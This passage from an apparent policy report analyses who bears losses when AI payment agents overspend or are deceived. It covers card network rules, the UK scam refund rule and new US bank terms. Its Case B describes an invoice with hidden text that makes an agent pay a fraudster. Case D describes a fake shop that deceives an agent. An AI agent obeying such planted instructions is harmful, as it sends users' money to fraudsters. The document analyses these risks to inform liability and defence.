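The rulebook, as quoted by TinyFish, also makes the cardholder responsible for what the agent provider does "as if the cardholder initiated the transaction." In Case A, this makes it very hard for the user to claim that the $900 charge was fraud. She can still complain to the airline or argue that the ticket isn't what the seller promised, but the airline sold the agent exactly the seat it ordered.

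Visa's controls might prevent the purchase. If the agent provider applies the user's $400 limit to the token, the payment fails. If the provider doesn't, it has apparently broken Visa's rules and could face a fine. The fine would go to Visa, so the user would need a claim against the provider to get her money back. Goodwin says that following the network's rules doesn't protect a provider from such claims.

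The provider therefore has some reason to enforce the limit, though doing so may reduce its immediate income. At the 4% fee that OpenAI introduced in early 2026, a provider would earn $36 on the $900 seat and nothing if it stopped the purchase. The threat of losing its registration would probably matter more to a large provider than a single fee. How much more depends on how often Visa checks and what it does when it finds a violation.

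Evidora's *Agentic Commerce, June 2026* (2026) reports that Visa has publicly confirmed that its zero-liability promise covers purchases initiated by AI agents. That seems to conflict with making the cardholder responsible for her agent. They could both be true if the promise protects her from a thief or an agent she never enrolled, but not from her own agent's bad decisions. Any narrower reading of the promise would still have to respect the federal limits on what cardholders owe.

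Visa has been developing dispute and fraud rules for agents, according to PPC Land, partly because banks expect calls from customers whose agents misunderstood them. TinyFish noted that Visa's public guides had no reason code for such disputes by July 2026. The company is expanding without waiting for those rules. PYMNTS's *Visa Credentials Reach 5.2 Billion as Network Expands Into Agentic Commerce* (2026) reports that Visa had nearly 50 AI partners in production by late October and expected the number to double in the coming months.

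### How much has Mastercard settled?

Mastercard launched its program, Agent Pay, in April 2025. It requires agents to register and gives them their own tokens. Mastercard planned to offer it to all its US cardholders by that year's holiday season, starting with customers of Citi and U.S. Bank.

Mastercard's rules on losses are less explicit than Visa's. FBT Gibbons found no mention of agents in Mastercard's public transaction rules in the spring of 2026, and the chargeback guide Mastercard published that May had no code for agents' mistakes. Like Suresh, the crypto payments company Eco says that under Agent Pay the issuer bears fraud losses on a valid token and consumers keep their chargeback rights. Eco adds that the payment must comply with the policy attached to the token. If that policy contains the $400 limit, the network can decline the $900 charge.

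If the limit is missing, the result could depend on which reason code the issuer chooses. Under 4837, the fraud code, the user claims that she didn't authorize the purchase. The airline can show a valid token, so the issuer may bear the loss if it accepts her claim. Under 4853, the code for complaints about the purchase, the airline should win by showing that it supplied the seat the agent ordered. The issuer then has a reason to reject the user's claim and refer her to the agent provider.

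Mastercard also offers Agent Pay for Machines, a version for businesses whose software pays other software. Mastercard promises spending limits that its system enforces and "guaranteed settlement" for payments by card or stablecoin. The guarantee means sellers can count on getting paid, but it doesn't help a company whose agent buys the wrong thing while staying under its limit.

### Why would American Express pay for an agent's mistake?

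American Express has offered to cover the kind of loss that Visa's rule leaves with the cardholder. It announced the offer in April 2026, along with tools for developers (Fortune, 2026). American Express' *The next generation of commerce* limits the offer to US credit cards that the company issues itself. The user must have approved a recorded "purchase intent", which is close to a mandate, and a registered agent must have sent that record to American Express. If the agent then makes a purchase that departs from the user's instruction, the company promises to protect the customer.

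In Case A, the user would first ask the airline to take back the $900 ticket. If it refused, she could claim the full $900 from American Express, not just the $500 above her limit, plus other reasonable costs caused directly by the mistake. The terms don't cover what happens if she takes the flight anyway, in which case full reimbursement would give her a free trip.

American Express may reject a claim over an agent's error if the user's instruction was subjective or impossible to verify, and it gives "best" and "really nice" as examples. Tearsheet's *How American Express is underwriting AI agent error to unlock trust* illustrates the protection with a user who asks for a "quiet hotel room under $250" and gets one beside a busy street. The price is easy to check, but "quiet" may be too subjective to qualify. This gives users a reason to write precise instructions, which are also easier for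 a bank to enforce.

American Express still described the protection as a future benefit in those terms. The specification for registering agents was unfinished in April, and the company reserved the right to change the terms or suspend agent purchases at any time.

American Express can probably afford to be generous. Suppose, with invented rates, that one agent order in 200 goes wrong and that customers return half of those purchases. If the average order is $218, as in Forter's count, claims on the other half would cost American Express about 55 cents per order. If it charges merchants 2.5%, it takes in about $5.45 on the same order. That fee has to cover many other costs, but agents that attract more spending could easily be worth the extra claims.

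American Express often deals directly with both the cardholder and the merchant, while Visa and Mastercard connect separate banks. According to eCommerceNews Australia, the company argues that this puts it in a better position to handle disputes and check purchases by agents. It can also refuse to cover an agent unless the agent's provider sends the user's instruction, which partly solves the problem of a precaution that requires two firms to act.

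But if American Express covers every mistake, the agent provider bears none of the direct cost. The public terms don't show whether American Express can recover a claim from the provider. American Express could still use its claims data to identify and remove providers whose agents make too many errors. Merchants also have reason to worry, since they have to deal with the returns first. Suresh points out that the promise protects the cardholder but doesn't settle which losses the merchant must absorb when an agent behaves badly.

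### How do the networks compare in Cases A to D?

The likely results below assume a registered agent with a valid token, except where a thief has stolen an ordinary card number.

| Case | Visa | Mastercard | American Express |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: the agent buys a $900 seat despite the $400 limit | The cardholder, unless the airline takes back the ticket | Probably the cardholder, but the rules are less explicit | American Express, if the claim meets its terms |
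| B: planted text makes the agent pay a fraudster | Unsettled; the merchant's side if the user can claim that nothing arrived | Unsettled; the same argument may work | Probably American Express or the merchant's side |
| C: a thief spends with credentials the agent holds | The issuer for a valid token, usually the merchant for an ordinary card number | The issuer for a valid token, usually the merchant for an ordinary card number | American Express or the merchant |
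| D: a fake shop deceives the agent | The merchant's side | The merchant's side | The merchant's side, or American Express if it signed up the shop |

The networks differ most clearly in Case A. Under Visa's rule, as under the federal exclusion for furnished cards, the issuer loses nothing directly when an agent overspends. The user has the strongest reason to watch the agent, even though she bought its services so she could watch less. American Express bears the loss itself, so it saves money whenever it stops a purchase that breaks the user's limit.

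The outcome in Case B depends on how the user frames her complaint. If she reports fraud, the issuer may answer that her own agent made the payment with a valid token. If she accepts that the payment counts as hers, she can complain that she paid for a flight and received nothing. Visa's rule that the cardholder is responsible for her agent's actions could help this second complaint. The chargeback would then go to the acquirer that accepted the fraudster as a merchant. With American Express, she could also argue that her agent departed from her recorded instruction by paying a stranger.

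Tokens reduce the likely loss in Case C, because a thief can do little with a stolen token, and they move that loss to the issuer. This gives the issuer a reason to check how the agent provider stores its credentials, while the merchant has less reason to examine each order from an approved agent. But if the issuer relies on Visa's registration check and Visa relies on the provider, nobody may check closely.

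In Case D, the agent stayed within the $400 limit and bought what the user wanted, so American Express might not count the purchase as an agent error. The user has an ordinary complaint that the ticket never came. If the fake shop has emptied its account and disappeared, the acquirer bears the loss. This gives acquirers a strong reason to examine new merchants before paying them, whether a person or an agent places the order.

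Visa and Mastercard now sell products for managing the risks of agents. They are also working with the payments company Ant International on a shared way to identify agents, according to Adams (2026), in *Payment giants battle the fear factor in agentic commerce*. Processors also see a market, and Suresh describes a score for each agent based on its returns, chargebacks and average order. A processor can follow an agent across thousands of shops, while a single shop may see it only a few times. Merchants are likely to pay for that service as long as they bear the cost of returns and disputes.

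All these programs depend on the network knowing that an agent is involved. If an agent types an ordinary card number into a checkout page, the merchant bears the usual liability for online fraud. The merchant then has a reason to block anything that looks automated, including agents doing what their users asked.

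## What happened when countries made banks refund scam victims?

Since October 7, 2024, UK banks have had to refund most victims of authorised push payment (APP) scams, in which a fraudster tricks someone into sending money. The older protection against unauthorized payments doesn't cover these victims because they made the payments themselves. In the United States, victims of these scams on Zelle, an instant-payment service that large banks own, usually have no federal right to a refund, although Zelle's own rules have required refunds for some impostor scams since 2023.

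The UK rule is the closest thing to an experiment on whether banks watch payments more carefully when they bear the loss. It raised banks' liability on a known date, and by much more for some banks than for others.

### What does the UK rule require?

Parliament told the Payment Systems Regulator (PSR) to write the rule for Faster Payments, which carries bank transfers almost instantly. The Bank of England wrote a similar one for CHAPS, a system for large same-day payments. The PSR's rule protects individuals, small charities and businesses with fewer than ten employees. The victim's bank must normally refund her within five business days and can then collect half the refund from the bank that received the money.

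Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the PSR commissioned from the consultancy, describes the main limits:

- The bank doesn't have to refund more than £85,000 per claim.
- It may deduct an excess of up to £100.
- It can refuse to pay if the customer didn't take enough care, for example by disregarding warnings or reporting the scam late. The PSR set a high bar for this exception. The bank has to prove gross negligence, which is much worse than ordinary carelessness.
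- It can't use the excess or the negligence exception against a customer whose vulnerability materially affected her ability to protect herself.

The rule doesn't cover payments abroad, payments to crypto exchanges, most transfers between a victim's own accounts, or disputes with genuine sellers over quality or delivery.

The most unusual part of the rule is that the receiving bank must pay part of the refund. Most large UK banks signed a voluntary code in 2019 under which they refunded many of their own customers. In 2023, banks in the code refunded 68% of their customers' losses, while firms outside it refunded 17%. But before the rule, banks generally paid nothing when stolen money arrived in an account they had opened for a criminal or a money mule (someone who moves funds for a criminal), whether or not they had signed the code. Their position was much like that of 1st Advantage, the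 US credit union in the Studco case. The rule raised the UK receiving bank's share of an eligible loss in the earlier formula from roughly zero to one half.

The rule may have reduced the share of losses that some sending banks bear. A bank that used to refund 68% of losses on its own, and now refunds 80% but recovers half of that from receiving banks, bears only 40%. If this split alone determined its behavior, such a bank would monitor its outgoing payments slightly less and its incoming payments much more.

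### What did the banks do differently?

Frontier Economics collected data from 23 payment firms that handle 95% of Faster Payments, and interviewed many of them. The firms most often reported improving how they monitored transactions and customers, with their own systems or with tools they bought. For outgoing payments, they also added warnings for particular kinds of scam and hired specialists to call customers who were about to send money to a fraudster. Bank staff call this "breaking the spell". For incoming payments, the firms concentrated on finding mule accounts.

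Firms outside the old code had refunded few victims, and they reported the biggest changes. One said the new liability prompted a review led by its chief executive and was "the main driver behind the investment" that followed. It built machine-learning models, began holding risky payments for review, and monitored incoming money more closely. Its losses were about 50% below its forecast. Banks in the code more often said the rule had sped up work they had already planned. The clearest exception was their work on mule accounts, where their liability was new.

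A separate law that took effect on October 30, 2024, also lets banks hold an outgoing payment for longer when they suspect fraud, according to Frontier Economics. The extra checks seem to fall mostly on risky payments, such as transfers to crypto exchanges, and use of Faster Payments has kept growing. Frontier doesn't estimate the cost of false declines and delays to honest customers, but before the refund rule began, the PSR put the cost of added friction and delay at £6 million to £25 million a year.

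Splitting the loss gave both banks a reason to act, but it didn't make them cooperate smoothly. Real-time data sharing helps little until most firms take part, and some smaller firms doubt that the benefit to them would justify the cost. Some people told Frontier that large banks were reluctant to investigate small claims that the receiving firm wanted to check. The split itself may contribute to this reluctance. If a £120 investigation would show that a £200 claim is false, investigating saves the two banks £80 in total. But a sending bank that pays for the investigation saves only its £100 share of the claim, so it is £20 better off paying the claim.

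### Did fraud fall?

The PSR's consultants found a fall in fraud, while the banks' trade association, UK Finance, reported a rise. They were measuring different things.

| Source | What it counts | Losses | Share refunded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Economics | Scams on Faster Payments, by the date of the payment | Down 21% in the rule's first year, compared with April–December 2023 | 65%, up from 54% before the rule |
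| UK Finance | All APP scams, including payments abroad and by larger companies, by the date the bank closed the claim | Up 19% in 2025, to £576.4 million | 61% |
| PSR | Only the Faster Payments claims that banks judged eligible | No comparison with the period before the rule | 88% from October 2024 to March 2026 |

The 21% fall in losses that Frontier reported equals about £73 million a year. The number of scam payments also fell, from about 39,600 a month to 34,700. Losses dropped from £181 to £116 for every £1 million sent, so a decline in the total amount sent can't explain the result.

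UK Finance's figures for 2025 include many older scams. Victims of investment fraud may take 18 months on average to report it, so claims that banks closed in 2025 often concerned payments made before the rule took effect. When Frontier grouped its data by claim date and left out investment scams, its results broadly matched UK Finance's. UK Finance replied that data organized by transaction date also gives an incomplete picture. That criticism is fair, because Frontier counted only losses reported within six months and can't yet say whether investment scams fell.

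In the first half of 2026, APP losses rose 22% from a year earlier to £316 million, and cases rose 25% to 138,345, according to Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026). Delayed reports are a weaker explanation for this increase. About 69% of the cases were purchase scams, in which someone pays for goods that never arrive. Buyers tend to notice fairly quickly, so most of these scams probably happened well after the rule began. Frontier's own data had shown small scams increasing again in the spring and summer of 2025.

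The figures are less alarming for payments the rule covers. According to PSR (2026), banks closed about 58,400 eligible claims in the first quarter of 2026, 6% fewer than in the third quarter of 2025. But refunds reached £72.6 million, the most in any quarter since the rule began. The 21% fall is therefore good evidence about the rule's first year but weak evidence about later periods.

### How much of the fall did the rule cause?

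Fraud was already declining before October 2024. *Final APP scam performance data released by PSR*, a summary by the consultancy Plenitude, reports that losses were 18% lower and cases 13% lower in the first half of 2024 than a year earlier. UK Finance credited better detection technology and growing consumer awareness for a 20% fall in cases over the full year, according to Which?'s *Fraud losses hit £1.17bn for second year running* (2025).

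The rule may still have contributed to this decline, because the PSR published the final version in December 2023, giving banks ten months to prepare. Some of the technology that UK Finance praised may have been part of that preparation. Frontier therefore used April to December 2023 as its baseline. Its 21% figure also includes any improvement that would have happened in 2024 without the rule.

Other policies changed at about the same time. Regulators extended a service that checks whether the name on a payment matches the account, though the largest banks had offered it since 2020. The law on delaying payments took effect three weeks after the refund rule. The rule also applied to the whole market at once, so there was no exempt group of similar UK banks for comparison.

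UK fraud might also have grown without the rule, in which case the rule reduced it by more than the measured fall. Ireland is a rough comparison because the UK was the only country that required refunds for APP scams, according to Seers's June 2026 report for Reuters. Irish losses from these scams have climbed to €74.8 million, and these scams' share of payment fraud rose from 35% in 2024 to more than 45%, according to The Dublin Channel's *Bank watchdog demands tougher action on scams*. The two countries differ in many ways, so this is only weak evidence that UK fraud would have grown without the rule.

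The best evidence comes from differences among UK firms. Before the rule, the firms with the highest rates of incoming fraud received 25 to 40 times as much scam money, relative to their total payments, as those with the lowest, so they had the most to lose from the new liability. The five worst firms cut their rates by 52% to 94%, while the five best cut theirs by at most 23%, and some made no progress.

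This pattern fits the theory, but there are other possible explanations. A firm with an unusually bad 2023 would probably have improved somewhat anyway, because bad years tend not to repeat. Firms with poor controls can also make large gains cheaply, and regulators were already pressing them to do so. In interviews, several firms described decisions they made after estimating what refunds would cost them, which supports the theory. Those firms had some reason to tell a regulator's consultants that its policy had worked, but they had as much reason to complain about its cost. The rule probably caused a substantial part of the first-year fall, though nobody can say how much.

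Some of the fraud may have moved to other types of payment. Losses on payments abroad, which the rule doesn't cover, rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. Scam payments to crypto exchanges grew from roughly £59 million to £153 million, though they were already increasing before the rule. The consumer group Which? (2026) also reports a sharp increase in scams that use transfers within the same bank, which the rule doesn't cover either.

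Frontier estimates that firms spent an extra £44 million to £56 million a year because of the PSR's scam policies, including £31 million to £42 million on detecting and preventing fraud. Total refunds stayed about the same because banks refunded a larger share of smaller losses. At the new 65% refund rate, a £73 million fall in fraud saves banks about £47 million in refunds. If the rule caused the whole fall, those savings roughly covered the banks' extra spending on prevention.

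The benefit to society as a whole is £17 million to £29 million a year. If unreported scams fell at the same rate as reported ones, and the rule caused all of the increase in payments abroad, the result ranges from a £4 million loss to an £8 million gain. Frontier still thinks the policies did more good than harm, since fraud would probably have grown without them. But the margin is small enough that the unmeasured cost of delaying honest payments could matter.

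The burden was also uneven. One firm's annual refund costs rose by the equivalent of 2.6% of its revenue. Some firms worried that others would respond by dropping risky customers, as the bank in the earlier example blocked agents. Frontier found no clear evidence that firms had left the market.

### Did victims become careless?

PSR sees no sign that customers take less care because they expect a refund, as banks had feared they would. Over the first 18 months, banks rejected only 3% of claims because the customer hadn't taken enough care, and the figure fell to 2% in early 2026.

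How often banks reject claims for gross negligence is a poor measure of customer carelessness, because it depends on how they apply a difficult test. Banks told Frontier that they struggled to use the exception even when they thought a customer had been careless. One firm used it to reject more than a quarter of its claims, while others never used it. Customers could also become considerably less careful without being grossly negligent.

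In a January 2025 survey, only 24% of consumers knew the rule existed, and only half of scam victims had asked for their money back. Refunds can't make people careless if they don't know about them, so the first year didn't really test that fear. Dishonest claims appear to be rare. Banks rejected 0.5% of claims by value because the customer had invented the scam, although a few banks suspected more invented claims than they could prove.

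The result may be different for AI agents, because agent providers will know who bears the loss from a scam, while shoppers may not. If banks have to refund every payment that a fraudster tricks an agent into making, the provider has less reason to spend money on making its agent harder to fool. The UK rule mostly covers people making their own decisions, so its results can't show how strong that effect would be.

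### Should platforms and phone companies pay too?

The UK rule puts the cost on banks, but many scams start elsewhere. According to UK Finance, 58% of APP cases in the first half of 2026 began on online platforms and 16% over phone networks, and each channel accounted for a third of the losses. In its *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), UK Finance accepts that refunds have improved outcomes for victims but argues that they aren't stopping fraud, and it wants tougher duties for the largest platforms. Banks would benefit from sharing the cost, but their argument is reasonable because they can't take down fake advertisements.

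Singapore, Australia and the European Union have all tried to make firms other than banks liable for scam losses too, and each has made whether a firm pays depend at least partly on what it did wrong.

Singapore's Shared Responsibility Framework, which took effect in December 2024, assigns duties to banks and phone companies. Banks must, for example, alert customers to outgoing payments and let them freeze their accounts at once, while phone companies must filter scam text messages. If the bank failed in a duty, it bears the loss. If the bank complied but the phone company didn't, the phone company pays. If both complied, the customer bears the loss, though she can still take a complaint to a dispute service. The framework covers phishing, in which a victim enters her login details on a fake site and the thief makes the payment. It doesn't cover the scams at the center of the UK rule, in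 which the victim sends the money herself.

With such a list, each firm knows exactly what to do, and phone companies have a financial reason to help. But a firm that has done everything on the list saves nothing by doing more. The US rules for business wires have the same weakness. To write the list, the regulator also has to know which precautions work. That is reasonable to assume for text messages but much less reasonable for AI agents, whose failures are still new.

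Australia's Scams Prevention Framework, which became law in February 2025, takes a broader approach by setting general duties to prevent, detect, report, disrupt and respond to scams. The government can apply these duties industry by industry, starting with banks, phone companies and some digital platforms. Firms that breach them can be fined more than A$50 million. Victims don't get an automatic refund, but they can seek compensation from a firm that failed in its duties, and more than one firm may have to contribute. This could make the company best placed to stop a scam liable for the loss, but someone has to work out who was at fault, which is expensive relative to a small loss such as a £360 plane ticket.

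The EU's Payment Services Regulation would combine refunds with recourse, the right to recover a payment from another party. Negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states reached a provisional deal on it in November 2025. Under the deal, a bank would have to refund a customer deceived by someone posing as the bank, and would also bear losses caused by its failure to use proper fraud controls. A platform that knew about fraudulent content and didn't remove it would have to repay the bank. The new rights don't apply yet, and firms will get a transition period after the regulation becomes law.

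The EU's condition for platforms resembles the actual-knowledge rule that protected 1st Advantage, except that a platform can't safely ignore a fake shop once a bank or a victim has reported it. The platform still has little reason to search for fake shops that nobody has reported. It's also unclear whether an agent provider would count as a platform, since the EU generally uses the term for services that publish other people's content.

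None of these three schemes has produced evidence comparable to the UK's. The UK may still move in their direction. The PSR's *APP scams policy roadmap* (2026) planned a consultation for December 2026 on collecting annual data about the platforms that fraudsters use, with a decision due in May 2027. Publishing the data may embarrass platforms, but it wouldn't make them pay. When the PSR began publishing banks' fraud figures in 2023, banks used them mainly to compare themselves with one another, and Frontier found little sign that publication alone changed their behaviour.

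### Who pays in the UK when someone tricks an agent?

The UK refund rule assumes that a fraudster deceived a person. *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, a December 2026 commentary from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London think tank, tests that assumption with the example of a small business whose AI agent pays routine invoices below £1,000. A fraudster sends an invoice with hidden instructions to use new bank details, and the agent pays him. This is the prompt injection in Case B.

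If the invoice is for £900, the result depends on how the law classifies the payment:

- If the payment was unauthorized, the business's bank refunds the full £900, and the receiving bank normally pays nothing.
- If it was an APP scam, each bank bears £450, less half of any excess.
- If it was authorized but wasn't an APP scam, the business bears the £900.

The first possibility depends on consent. Under the Payment Services Regulations 2017, a payment is authorized only if the payer consented to it. Payers can consent in advance, without approving each transaction, so the bank can argue that the business consented when it told the agent to pay invoices. The business can answer that it never agreed to let a stranger's hidden text determine where the money went. As RUSI points out, permission to pay existing suppliers at verified bank details is much narrower than permission to choose the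 recipients, but the rules don't specify which permission a customer grants when setting up an agent.

The UK customer has one advantage over an American debit card user. The UK regulations contain no general exclusion for payments made by someone she gave her card or login to, so a dispute can focus on what she agreed to. Under those regulations, a record that someone used the right credentials also isn't necessarily enough to prove that she authorized the payment. But she can lose her protection if she was grossly negligent with her credentials, and a bank might argue that giving an agent her password was grossly negligent.

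The second possibility depends on the definition of an APP scam, which requires the fraudster to "manipulate, deceive or persuade a consumer" into transferring money. In RUSI's example, the fraudster manipulated only software. A court could decide that deceiving the agent amounts to deceiving the business that relies on it. If it didn't, the business could be denied a refund for an unauthorized payment because the payment counted as authorized, and a refund for an APP scam because no person was deceived.

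The same gap affects Case D, in which a fake shop deceives the agent. RUSI reports that fraudsters copied the website of the shoe retailer Russell & Bromley after the company collapsed in January 2026 and the site closed. By June, ChatGPT was including some of the copies in its answers to shoppers. A person who followed such a recommendation and paid by bank transfer could claim a refund as a deceived consumer. If her agent had found the same site and paid without asking her, she might not qualify, even though the loss would be the same. Paying by card avoids this problem because she can dispute the charge if the goods never arrive.

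Case A involves no scam. The agent buys a $900 ticket despite a $400 limit, so the user can claim only if the payment fell outside her consent. To make that easier to judge, the law firm Ashfords suggests in *When an AI agent makes the wrong payment, who carries the loss?* (2026) that providers turn consent into limits a system can apply, such as maximum amounts, approved payees and an expiry date. A $900 payment would then clearly break the mandate. Such limits are less useful when an agent stays within them but still does something the user didn't expect, such as paying a genuine invoice twice. Ashfords also warns that the agent provider, wallet, bank and merchant may each describe itself as a limited technical intermediary, so every contract leaves the loss with someone else.

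Even if the refund rule covered agents, some of the controls that UK banks added wouldn't work on them. A warning screen or phone call can make a customer reconsider only if she is making the payment herself. An agent might read past the warning or, in Case B, follow the fraudster's instructions about how to answer it. It would also be hard to say whether the customer had ignored a warning that only her agent saw. Controls on incoming money avoid these problems, since a mule account looks much the same whether a person or an agent sent the payment. When agents make payments, charging the receiving bank for half the loss may therefore prevent more fraud than charging the sender's bank for the other half.

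In July 2026, HM Treasury acknowledged in *Modernising payment services regulation* (2026) that the 2017 regulations predate AI agents, and asked whether the provisions on authentication, consent and liability for unauthorized payments need to change. The consultation closed on October 6, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Modernising Payment Services Regulation HM Treasury Consultation* (2026). The Treasury's question doesn't mention the definition of an APP scam, which is part of the PSR's refund rule. The PSR's list of topics for its December consultation includes investment scams, the standard of caution and disputes with genuine sellers, but not AI agents.

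## How have banks and platforms responded to AI agents so far?

American banks have acted before courts or regulators have decided who pays for an agent's mistakes. Within weeks of Meta launching Muse in September 2026, several of the largest blocked other companies' agents from moving customers' money. By late November, several had also told customers that anything an outside agent does in their accounts may be treated as the customer's own action. Amazon had already gone to court to keep another company's shopping agent off its site.

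### Which banks keep agents out?

The first public response was a joint warning from a group of global banks in September. They said shopping agents risked outpacing consumer protections and industry standards, and could expose card details and weaken payment security, according to Revell (2026), in *Banks warn AI shopping agents could increase risk of scams, fraud*.

Banks' restrictions on AI agents followed in October. *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026) reports that JPMorgan Chase told investors it would block AI agents from customers' accounts because of the risk of "rogue agents", which could number in the thousands. The bank won't let outside agents in until it has finished building its own tools to protect customers. Citi doesn't allow outside agents to log in to accounts or make transactions. Bank of America is limiting agents' access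 to deposits while it works out who is liable for the payments they make, and it wants a person to approve any money that leaves an account.

The brokerage firm Charles Schwab took the same position that week and was blocking Muse dozens of times a week, according to PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won't Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026). Authorized connectors, which are services that a customer permits to see her account data, can still read balances at these firms. A few dozen attempts a week is very few for a firm of Schwab's size, so it loses very little business today by refusing them.

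### Who pays under the new terms?

JPMorgan's terms, changed on October 27, bar third parties from logging in with a customer's details. A customer who gives an outside agent access anyway accepts all the risks and losses, even if the agent does something the customer didn't intend. Colliander (2026) adds in *Bankerna*, a Swedish overview of the changes, that Bank of America warned its customers the same day not to give agents their login details. PNC changed its terms in mid-November, and Citizens emailed its customers a similar message.

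Citi went further that week. Under a clause described in the Korean news report *씨티은행, AI 에이전트가 해킹당해도 고객 책임* (송, 2026), once a customer gives an agent her login details, Citi treats everything the agent does as authorized by her. If the details leak from the agent, Citi also treats what the thief does with them as authorized by her. The customer must monitor the agent herself, and Citi accepts no duty to check whether it is following her instructions. The bank said it wanted to make clear that customers are responsible for activity through the agents they let in. The clause doesn't apply to Citi's own agents.

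Wells Fargo's new terms took effect on November 24. The bank's summary for customers, *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026), explains that requests from an outside AI tool "may be treated as if they came directly from you". The agreement's new section on agents is firmer, with their transactions "deemed to have been initiated and authorized directly by you" (quoted in Faisal, *Wells Fargo's New Rule*, 2026). This applies even if someone manipulated the agent through prompt injection, as in Case B. Wells Fargo adds that it does "not monitor, screen, or review" what agents do.

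Wells Fargo also makes customers responsible for withdrawing an agent's authority in time, keeping evidence of the withdrawal, and showing it to the bank on request. It appears to be the first bank to ask for such proof, according to an American Banker report that Colliander cites. A spokesperson said that customers can grant and withdraw an agent's access outside the bank's systems, where the bank can't always see it. But customers may not be able to verify the withdrawal either, because they may have only the agent provider's word that the access has ended.

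| Bank | Can an outside agent move money? | Losses the bank assigns to the customer | Unusual feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | No | All losses from an outside agent she lets in | Bars third parties from using her login |
| Bank of America | No, while it works out who is liable | Those from agents that use her login | Is writing liability rules with agent developers |
| Citi | No | Those from the agent and from anyone who gets her login through it | Covers a hacked agent, but not Citi's own agents |
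| Wells Fargo | Possibly, but the bank can block particular tools | Those from the agent, even beyond its authority | Asks for proof that she withdrew access |

The changes are smaller than they look because the banks' terms were already broad. Under the May 2026 version of Wells Fargo's *Online Access Agreement*, a customer authorized everything her representatives did, "including those you did not want or intend". But it defined a representative as a person, so whether it covered software was open to argument. An older version of Citi's *Terms & Conditions* treated any access with valid codes as authorized, no matter who used them. The new clauses mainly make clear that the banks intend to apply the same approach to AI agents.

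### Can a bank make customers give up their protection?

Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, an agreement can give a consumer more protection but can't waive any right the Act gives her. If a payment is unauthorized under the Act, the $50 and $500 limits on her liability therefore apply even if the bank calls it authorized in its terms.

This rule protects her only where the Act gives her a right. When an agent overspends, as in Case A, she probably already bears the loss under the exclusion for furnished access devices, so the new terms change little. They also change little in Case D if the agent sends a bank transfer to a fake shop. Case B is uncertain with or without the new terms.

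Citi's clause on leaked logins looks the most vulnerable. It covers the thief in Case C, even though the customer never gave him her login. A term that made her pay for everything he took would deny her the limits the Act guarantees.

Wells Fargo's demand for proof has a similar problem. Under the Act, a customer only has to notify the bank to end her responsibility for later transfers, and the bank has the burden of proof. The bank probably can't shift that burden to her by contract, so she shouldn't lose her claim just because she can't produce a record of switching the agent off.

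Colliander quotes Elaine Duffus, a consultant at the compliance firm Wolters Kluwer, who asks what happens if a customer can show that she ordered the agent to stop but it carries on by itself. That depends on whether the customer also told the bank. If she told only the agent provider, she probably still bears the cost of later payments.

Citi, JPMorgan and Wells Fargo can partly answer all these objections because each limits its terms to what the law allows. Read literally, such terms can't take away a right that the Act protects, so they are harder to strike down. They may still mislead a customer who doesn't know what the law allows. The CFPB warned in a 2024 circular that adding words like "subject to applicable law" doesn't cure a deceptive term, but it withdrew the circular in 2025.

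Article 4A also prevents banks from changing some of its loss rules in contracts with companies, but those rules would probably still leave companies with most of the losses their agents cause.

A court may not settle any of this for a long time. Wells Fargo's customers agree to binding arbitration for most disputes and give up the right to sue as a group. Arbitration sets no precedent, so the bank could lose one claim and keep using the same term against other customers. The Act does make small claims more worthwhile, because a customer who wins can recover legal fees and, in an individual case, $100 to $1,000 in additional damages. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* expect agents to test the limits of consumer protection law.

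Regulators could act sooner. By early December they were reportedly examining whether banks are unfairly trying to hold customers liable (PYMNTS, *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks' Agentic AI Policies*, 2026). That would be a change for the federal banking agencies, which had left AI agents out of their guidance that year. State attorneys general have urged Congress to do the opposite (Pape, *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*, 2026).

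Even a term that no court would enforce can affect a bank's incentives, because some customers will believe it and never ask for their money back. In the earlier monitoring example, the bank chose thorough monitoring only if it bore more than about 83% of the losses. Suppose the law makes it bear all of them, but a quarter of the victims don't claim because of the new terms. The bank then bears 75%. Including its share of the losses, basic monitoring would cost the bank $200,000 and thorough monitoring $210,000, so it chooses basic monitoring.

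### Why do banks want outside agents kept out?

Bank of America's explanation is that nobody knows who would be liable, which is at least partly true because the law on overspending and hijacked agents is unsettled. PYMNTS reports that the bank is also writing liability rules with agent developers, which suggests it isn't only trying to keep agents out. But unclear liability can't be the whole explanation, because JPMorgan and Citi have written terms that leave the losses with customers and still don't let outside agents move money.

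Security is a better explanation for the ban on shared passwords. An agent given a password to pay one $380 airfare could also use it to see every account and empty the savings. CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* reported in October that banks had detected personal AI agents inside customers' accounts. Abdullahi (2026), in *Major US Banks Move to Block AI Agents Over Account Access Concerns*, also attributes the restrictions to worries about credentials and permissions. Read-only access fits this explanation, since an agent that can only see a balance can't send the money to a fraudster, though it can still leak private information.

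The third explanation is that agents could cost banks money. The average US checking account pays 0.1%, and an agent could move a household's spare cash into accounts that pay between 3.3% and 5%. Albu cites these figures from a report by the chief economist of Apollo, an investment firm. JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that earn no interest. Paying 3% on those deposits would cost the three banks $47 billion a year, or nearly half their combined annual earnings.

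That estimate is a ceiling, because people need some of the money for bills and many will never use an agent. Even so, deposits might matter more to a bank than fraud. Suppose a customer keeps $10,000 in a checking account that pays 0.1%. If the bank had to pay 3% to keep the money, it would pay another $290 a year in interest. In the earlier example, bad payments cost 40 cents per agent payment. If the customer's agent made 50 payments a year and the bank covered every loss, it would lose $20 a year.

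The banks' own products also fit this explanation. JPMorgan is building a tool called Smart Cash to move customers' idle money, and Schwab is introducing an assistant named Charley. Luca Cian, a University of Virginia professor quoted by Colliander, says banks are locking out other companies' agents while building their own. A bank that worried only about agents' mistakes would also worry about its own agents, though it can test and control those.

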